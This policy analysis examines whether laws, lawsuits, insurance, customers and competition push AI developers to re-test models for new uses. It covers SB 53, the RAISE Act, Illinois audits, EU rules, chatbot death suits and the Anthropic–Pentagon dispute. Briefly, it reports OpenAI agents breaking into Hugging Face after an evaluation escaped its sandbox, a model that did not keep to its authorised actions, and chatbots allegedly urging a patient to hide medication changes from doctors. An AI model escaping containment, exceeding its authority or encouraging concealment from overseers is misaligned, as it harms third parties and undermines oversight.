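California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must list the model's intended uses. Large developers, those with more than $500m in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

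The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer must run the tests it commits to there. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. The developer must also explain in the framework how it decides whether it has modified a model substantially enough to need a new report, so it largely sets that threshold itself.

SB 53 wouldn't require anything new of the developer in the job-screening example. The existing report might list writing and research as the model's intended uses, and the advertisement would make that list out of date. But the duty to report arises when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and this developer has released neither.

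SB 53 is also limited to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of property damage, and in which the model helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes human control. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of women would do great harm but fall well outside this definition.

Suppose the developer also let the chatbot read applicants' emails and send rejections by itself. The developer might decide that this bigger change was a substantial modification, and would then have to publish a new report. But the required risk assessments would still cover catastrophes, not whether the chatbot rejected the right people.

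New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026) and doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other companies' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A recruitment firm that turned another company's chatbot into a screening tool would therefore have no duty under the RAISE Act, but in Europe it would have most of the duties.

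American discrimination law applies whether a person or a chatbot rejects an applicant. Since 2023, New York City has also required employers to get an independent bias audit within the year before they use certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women, women's selection rate would be 0.7 times men's. The duty to get an audit depends on how the tool is used, so it could apply to an unmodified chatbot, but it falls on the employer, not the developer that advertised the chatbot.

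### What the audit laws add

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the results. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of its published documents, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

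The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. That could expose a company that promised a test and didn't run it. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat any tests or look for uses that the framework doesn't cover. In the example, an auditor could report full compliance even though nobody had tested the chatbot on job applications.

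The audit law may still encourage some re-evaluation. If a developer promised in its framework to run new tests whenever a model gained access to new tools, an auditor would check whether the developer had kept that promise, and the state could fine it if it hadn't. But a developer that expects this has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no company has to use one. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only people on the register may carry out audits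 that the law covers, and they must meet standards of independence.

Under these laws, both audits and new tests would remain optional for the developer in the example. An audit could still benefit the company under SB 813. In a later lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

These laws could matter more later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Requiring audits will only be useful if there are competent auditors, so it makes some sense to set standards first. But an audit requirement would help with the job-screening problem only if it covered new uses.

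### The White House accord

At the national level, the United States has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

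The reported commitments concern how the companies manage AI development and don't include a new study each time a company advertises a model for another purpose. The accord therefore gives companies no obvious new reason to retest in the job-screening case. It may encourage other kinds of testing, such as the outside assessments that OpenAI has linked to it.

### An alleged breach and other early evidence

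Developers have responded to the laws by writing documents such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether developers follow those documents, and an early dispute over SB 53 shows why.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said that a High rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

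OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

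The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation was unproven when Nolan reported it.

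SB 53 protects statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception could help OpenAI against a claim that it misled the public, but not against a claim that it failed to follow its framework. The second claim would depend on what the framework meant. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers would learn that vague wording can protect them. If the court rejected it, they might write their rules more carefully or promise less.

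The second notable legal action cited consumer-protection and privacy laws rather than a frontier law. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. They said OpenAI might have violated those laws and told it to preserve its records. None of the 15 represents California, New York or Illinois.

They also demanded that OpenAI stop certain internal cyber evaluations until it showed it could run them safely. The demand is understandable, since the break-in began with an evaluation that escaped its test environment, but it shows that testing can create legal trouble as well as prevent it. This risk is small for a developer whose tests compare CVs and much larger for one that tests whether a model can break into computers.

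The fines may not do much to encourage testing either. SB 53's maximum is $1m per violation, which legislators cut from $10m while revising the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The $1m maximum is half the cost of the $2m safety study in the earlier examples, and only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer might commit several violations, and a public finding against it could cost more than the fine. Still, drug makers missed many deadlines for required studies in children when the FDA couldn't fine them, which is a reason to expect late or incomplete work when penalties are weak.

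European fines can be far larger. A developer with €1bn in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to €30m for selling an untested hiring system. If it put the chance of that fine at 5%, the expected cost would be €1.5m. That alone wouldn't justify a €2m study, though the authority might also force the product off the market.

### Cost, box-ticking and delay

Testing rules can be especially expensive for small companies, because a study costs about the same whether a product has a hundred customers or a million. To address this, the state laws apply only to developers that train the largest models, and they require less of those with revenue of $500m or less. These exemptions cover nearly every company that adapts a model for a particular job, and many new uses begin with such adaptations.

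The EU AI Act puts duties on such companies, whatever their size, if the use is high-risk. A five-person recruitment start-up could therefore have to carry out a conformity assessment of its screening tool. The developer's duty to help should reduce the cost, and the AI Office may publish free template contracts for builders and suppliers. Small companies also face the lower of the Act's two limits on fines. For a start-up with €2m in turnover, the maximum would be €60,000, much less than a thorough study would cost. This relief makes the law more affordable for small firms but also gives them less reason to test.

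Developers also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state laws and note that the Trump administration strongly opposed laws of this kind. The states have tried to limit the problem. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and Illinois lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, provided that standard includes independent audits.

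Another objection is that companies will do the paperwork and change little else. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 amounts to choosing a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) makes a similar point about Illinois, where auditors will check companies against their own standards. A company that sets itself low standards could pass every year.

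Supporters can answer that these audits are still better than relying on a company's word. Illinois requires the auditor to explain any serious departure from the rules and recommend improvements. Outsiders will be able to compare the published reports, so a customer could notice if one developer's framework covered far less than its rivals'. That seems right for the dangers the frameworks cover, but those are catastrophes. A customer couldn't learn from the frameworks whether a chatbot is good at reading CVs, so they don't help a job applicant.

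Europe's rules for high-risk systems are less open to this objection because the tests must suit the system's purpose. But the developer of a hiring tool assesses the tool itself, and it might choose an easy test or a convenient set of CVs. New York City does require an outside auditor, but the audit measures differences between groups and not whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose applicants at random could do very well.

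Finally, testing can delay useful products. The state laws cause little delay, since a developer can publish its report on the day of release. The European rules can delay a product more, because a company must finish its assessment before it sells a high-risk system. If a good screening tool would help people whom human recruiters overlook find jobs, a six-month delay would harm those people.

The EU has partly accepted this argument by giving companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules on hiring tools. As a result, applicants may face untested screening tools in the meantime. For a use like hiring, a developer could reduce the conflict by starting with a small trial in which recruiters read every application themselves and the chatbot's scores don't affect anyone. The developer could then learn how the chatbot performs on real applicants well before December 2027.

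## Liability, insurance, customers and competition

Even where no statute requires a test, a developer can have financial reasons to test a new use. People injured by an untested use can sue the developer, insurers can refuse to cover it, and customers can ask for test results before they sign a contract. Competition mostly discourages testing, because a developer that stops to run a study may lose sales to one that doesn't.

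### How courts treat a use the developer didn't intend

Suppose someone with epilepsy asks a general chatbot for a plan to stop taking their medicine, follows it, and dies. In an American court, the family could argue that the developer was negligent. If many people ask the chatbot about medicines, a reasonable company would arguably have tested the answers. The family could also argue that the chatbot's design was defective, usually by describing a safer version the developer could have built, such as one that refuses to write such a plan. Or they could argue that the developer failed to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about.

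These arguments all depend on what the developer could foresee. Manufacturers are generally liable for harm from uses they could reasonably have expected, including some misuse, not just those they intended. Stating a narrow purpose therefore protects a company less in a lawsuit than under the FDA's device rules. American courts also tend to assume that a manufacturer knows what reasonable testing would have shown, so a company gains less by not testing.

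IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer who died in February 2026. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. To show that a safer design was possible, they cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit but gave less weight to the guidance on medical advice.

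The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. But OpenAI has also said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee questions about medicines.

### The suits over emotional support

Foreseeability is already in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and blamed, among other things, his "unforeseeable use" of it. The company pointed out that its terms of service prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

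If courts accepted that defence, a developer could protect itself by banning a use in its terms, which costs far less than testing for it. But the defence should get weaker with each case, because after several complaints describe the same change in use, the next developer can hardly say that nobody could have expected it. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes one such complaint, in which the mother of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT went from being his "super-powered resource" to a friend and then an unlicensed therapist.

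A developer may be able to foresee a kind of use without foreseeing what one user will do. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument could succeed even if a court decided that OpenAI should have tested how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

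*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was filed in October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product, which design-defect law applies to, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

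The case never reached a verdict. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others, on terms that weren't immediately available. A settlement may compensate a family, but other developers don't learn from it how much testing a court would expect.

*Raine* could still provide an answer. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among the eight cases in the original request, five of which involve a death. The families' lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the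 proceeding. None of these claims has produced a reported verdict. In April a federal court decided only that two suits over a man who killed his mother and himself could proceed side by side (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. The examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Medical and tax advice are everyday uses that companies' safety frameworks don't cover.

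Recent verdicts against other technology companies may make developers take these suits more seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports March 2026 verdicts against social media companies in New Mexico and California state courts over harm to young users. Chatbots are a different kind of product, but many of the claims are similar.

### What the companies changed

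In autumn 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors. It also changed its default model and tested how the new version responded to people in distress.

Of these changes, only OpenAI's tests were a re-evaluation. Character.AI withdrew the use instead, which was quick and may well have protected teenagers, but didn't show which conversations had been harmful or whether a safer version could have helped lonely children. Liability gives a company a reason to reduce harm, and testing is only one way to do that.

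The suits probably sped up the changes. Thubron describes OpenAI's changes as a result of the *Raine* suit, but the company was also facing new state legislation. Comparing companies that had been sued with similar ones that hadn't would make the effect of lawsuits easier to measure, but this would be hard to do because there are so few large chatbot companies.

Complaints continued after OpenAI introduced its new protections. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died months later, in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT had access to his age and failed to alert anyone when he asked about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want children's access restricted until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. If a court ordered this, the lawsuit would lead directly to a third-party evaluation.

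### When the developer can't pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It reported liabilities of $50m to $100m, and Disney offered $20m for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. A court approved the bidding rules on 4 November (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)).

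Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company cited high development costs. Its founders and dozens of other employees had also left for Google in 2024. The bankruptcy therefore can't be attributed to lawsuits alone.

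Whatever the cause, anyone with a new claim now has to compete with the company's other creditors. This is the problem Shavell describes, in which a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Claimants can instead sue a richer partner. Google was also a defendant in *Garcia* and joined the settlement, although the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that it had denied any role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Large companies that expect to be sued over a partner's product have a reason to ask, before signing a deal, how the partner tested it.

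### When an internal test helps the other side

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a safety report that engineers wrote for colleagues may end up in front of a jury. Lawyers can sometimes keep a study confidential if they commissioned it to prepare for a lawsuit, but copying a lawyer into an email about a routine test doesn't make the test secret.

The Raines' complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own monitoring. Orlins, a public defender who is highly critical of OpenAI, reports in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that the complaint says the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI also cites its records, which it says show that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times.

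A test hurts the developer most in court when it reveals a serious fault and the developer releases the product anyway. The test report then helps to prove that the developer knew about the danger, which in some states can support punitive damages, money a court adds to compensation as punishment. If the developer fixes the fault, the report is much less harmful and may show that the developer was careful. Fear of lawsuits is therefore most likely to discourage developers from studying faults they don't expect to be able to fix.

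Federal courts don't let a claimant use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. But California's courts allow such evidence in some product cases, and most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. Even there, a developer that doesn't fix a known fault risks far more expensive lawsuits if that fault injures someone else.

Safety testing can also create liability. Iowa's October complaint includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents that broke into Hugging Face.

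### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on a developer's servers. It exempts free, open-source software that people develop outside any business activity.

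A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its instructions, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

A developer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the fault, though member states may limit this defence. The developer's own knowledge makes no difference. If an ordinary test would have shown that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, the developer can't escape liability by saying it never ran the test.

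The directive can also make a company liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product. Where product-safety law doesn't already define a substantial modification, the directive defines it as a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee and that alters or increases the danger. An application builder that turned a writing assistant into a medication adviser could therefore become liable as its manufacturer. The model's developer could still be liable if it supplied a defective model. A developer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

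Under this definition, if a developer lists a use in its first risk assessment, a builder that later adapts the product for that use may not have modified it substantially, so more of the liability could stay with the developer. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise listing fewer uses, but this would offer limited protection, because a court can decide that a use was foreseeable even if no one wrote it down.

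The rules on evidence give developers another reason to test. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that never tested would avoid having to disclose unfavorable results, but it would also lack test evidence to rebut the claimant's case.

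The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it gives a developer no reason to check whether its chatbot rejects job applicants unfairly. It is too new for anyone to measure its effect on testing.

### Insurers

An insurer could encourage testing by charging less to cover a product that has passed a suitable test. A company that skipped the test would then pay a higher premium now, in addition to risking a lawsuit years later.

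So far, many insurers have moved towards excluding AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. In November that year, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

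A solvent company that loses insurance cover for a harm must pay more of the damages itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent the harm. But a policy exclusion usually applies whether or not the company has tested its product, so testing doesn't restore the cover. If the company has few assets, an exclusion may leave victims unpaid.

Some newer policies require an assessment of the AI system before cover begins. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it and compensates the customer if the model later performs much worse, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to a standard that requires outside testing. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured guarantees about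 AI performance after examining evidence of how well each system works.

When an insurance policy guarantees an AI model's performance on a named task, its price has to depend on that task. A model that sorts invoices correctly 99% of the time may sort medical scans much less well, so an insurer that covered it for invoices would have good reason to want new evidence before covering it for scans. This is the clearest way insurance could lead to re-evaluation, but insurers rarely publish their prices, so it isn't possible to say how much cheaper a tested use is to insure.

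The saving on insurance would have to be large to justify a safety study. If a $2m study reduced a developer's premium by $300,000 a year, it would take nearly seven years to pay for itself, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### What large customers ask for

Customers, the largest of which is the US government, can require tests before they buy. In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A chatbot that drafts letters for a benefits office probably wouldn't count, but it would if it began deciding who received benefits.

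A new use, rather than a new model, therefore triggers the rules, so they suit the problem better than most laws on frontier models do. The agency must do the testing, but under companion guidance on contracts it should ask the seller for documentation and for notice of new AI features. Agencies can waive some of the requirements, and the rules don't cover national security systems.

Contracts between companies can have a similar effect. Microsoft promises to protect customers that build on its OpenAI models from copyright suits only if they test their own products for copied material, deal with any significant problem, and keep the test report. This gives them a financial reason to run a new test. But the promise covers only copyright, and a product that passes the test could still give bad medical advice.

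Smaller buyers, such as small hospitals, have less power to negotiate with a dominant supplier. Large customers' demands can help them if the seller gives every customer the same report, but only if both groups use the system in similar ways.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers can also press a developer to support uses that it doesn't consider safe. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was renegotiating its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, under a contract worth up to $200m. Anthropic wanted to prohibit Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

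Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. A good enough study could in principle resolve the first objection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that February that the company had offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department hadn't accepted. The second objection is moral and would apply even if the surveillance were perfectly accurate.

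The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide which military operations are acceptable. This argument has some merit, because elected governments and the law are meant to control the armed forces, and a commander would have a serious problem if software refused a lawful task during an operation. But a supplier's warning that its product hasn't been shown to work in a weapon is useful no matter who makes the final decision.

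On 27 February, after talks had broken down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for foreign adversaries, and said military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with it. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

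Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the supply chain designation under one of these laws was "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the designation was punishment for Anthropic's public criticism and that the department had misunderstood how the company's technology works.

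The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own work and from work its contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic across the federal government.

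Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case in October (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

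Anthropic had warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, far more than the contract was worth. If other developers expect the same treatment, saying a model isn't ready for a use becomes very expensive. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling could discourage companies from setting safeguards at all (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A developer that expects this treatment might still run the tests to learn how its model behaves in a weapon, but it would have less reason to publish a bad result or to refuse the sale because of one.

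### What a delay costs

Competition discourages testing mainly because the delay can cost a developer more than the study itself. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10m a month from a new legal-advice product, and a proper study would take three months and cost $2m. If customers are willing to wait, the developer earns its money later and loses little. If a rival launches first and takes a fifth of the customers for two years, the developer loses $2m a month for 24 months, or $48m.

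Developers can reduce this cost by starting the study while they are still building the product, or by launching first to a small group. When people adopt a use on their own, developers can do neither, but there is no launch to delay, so the study reduces sales only if its results are bad.

Anthropic used a version of this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had been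 slow to act and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

The argument is reasonable for dangers that affect everyone. If a rival's model can help someone build a weapon, the public gains little from Anthropic's absence. The argument is much weaker for ordinary new uses. When a developer delays a medical chatbot to test it, its patients are safer whatever its rivals do, unless those patients switch to a worse product in the meantime. The argument is also convenient for the company making it, since every developer can say that somebody else is less careful.

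Competition doesn't explain everything Anthropic does. It published the revised policy on 24 February, three days before the government punished it for refusing the Pentagon's terms. In the same week, it decided that competition ruled out pausing alone, yet risked losing billions of dollars rather than allow two uses.

Investors can add to the pressure for speed. They valued Character.AI at more than $1bn in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). They were paying for the business they expected it to become. A year spent studying how teenagers used the app would have slowed its growth at a time when the harm wasn't yet visible and the lawsuits hadn't begun.

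### Why companies delayed releases in 2026

Yet some companies delayed products in 2026. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*), although he implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

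No law is known to have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had legal reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, 15 attorneys general had written to it in August, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. Another incident could have made those inquiries much more serious.

Reputation and sales were both reasons to fix this fault. A company that lets an agent use its email and bank account needs the agent to do what it was told and nothing more, so the fault made the product less useful as well as less safe. A developer has a stronger reason to fix a fault that customers would notice than one they wouldn't, such as slightly unfair scoring of job applicants.

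The delay probably also did OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a new flagship to sell, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic and Google both announced strong models in late September, which should have made waiting harder, but OpenAI could still compete with its existing flagship while it held back the improvement.

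All of these explanations fit, and the public record doesn't show which was decisive. A company whose product has other problems also has a reason to attribute a delay to safety. Still, OpenAI acted on a safety test result even though doing so set it back, so the test served its purpose. The reported concern was the model's own behavior, however, and nobody has reported that OpenAI or Meta held back a release in 2026 to study how well a model gives legal advice or comforts lonely people.
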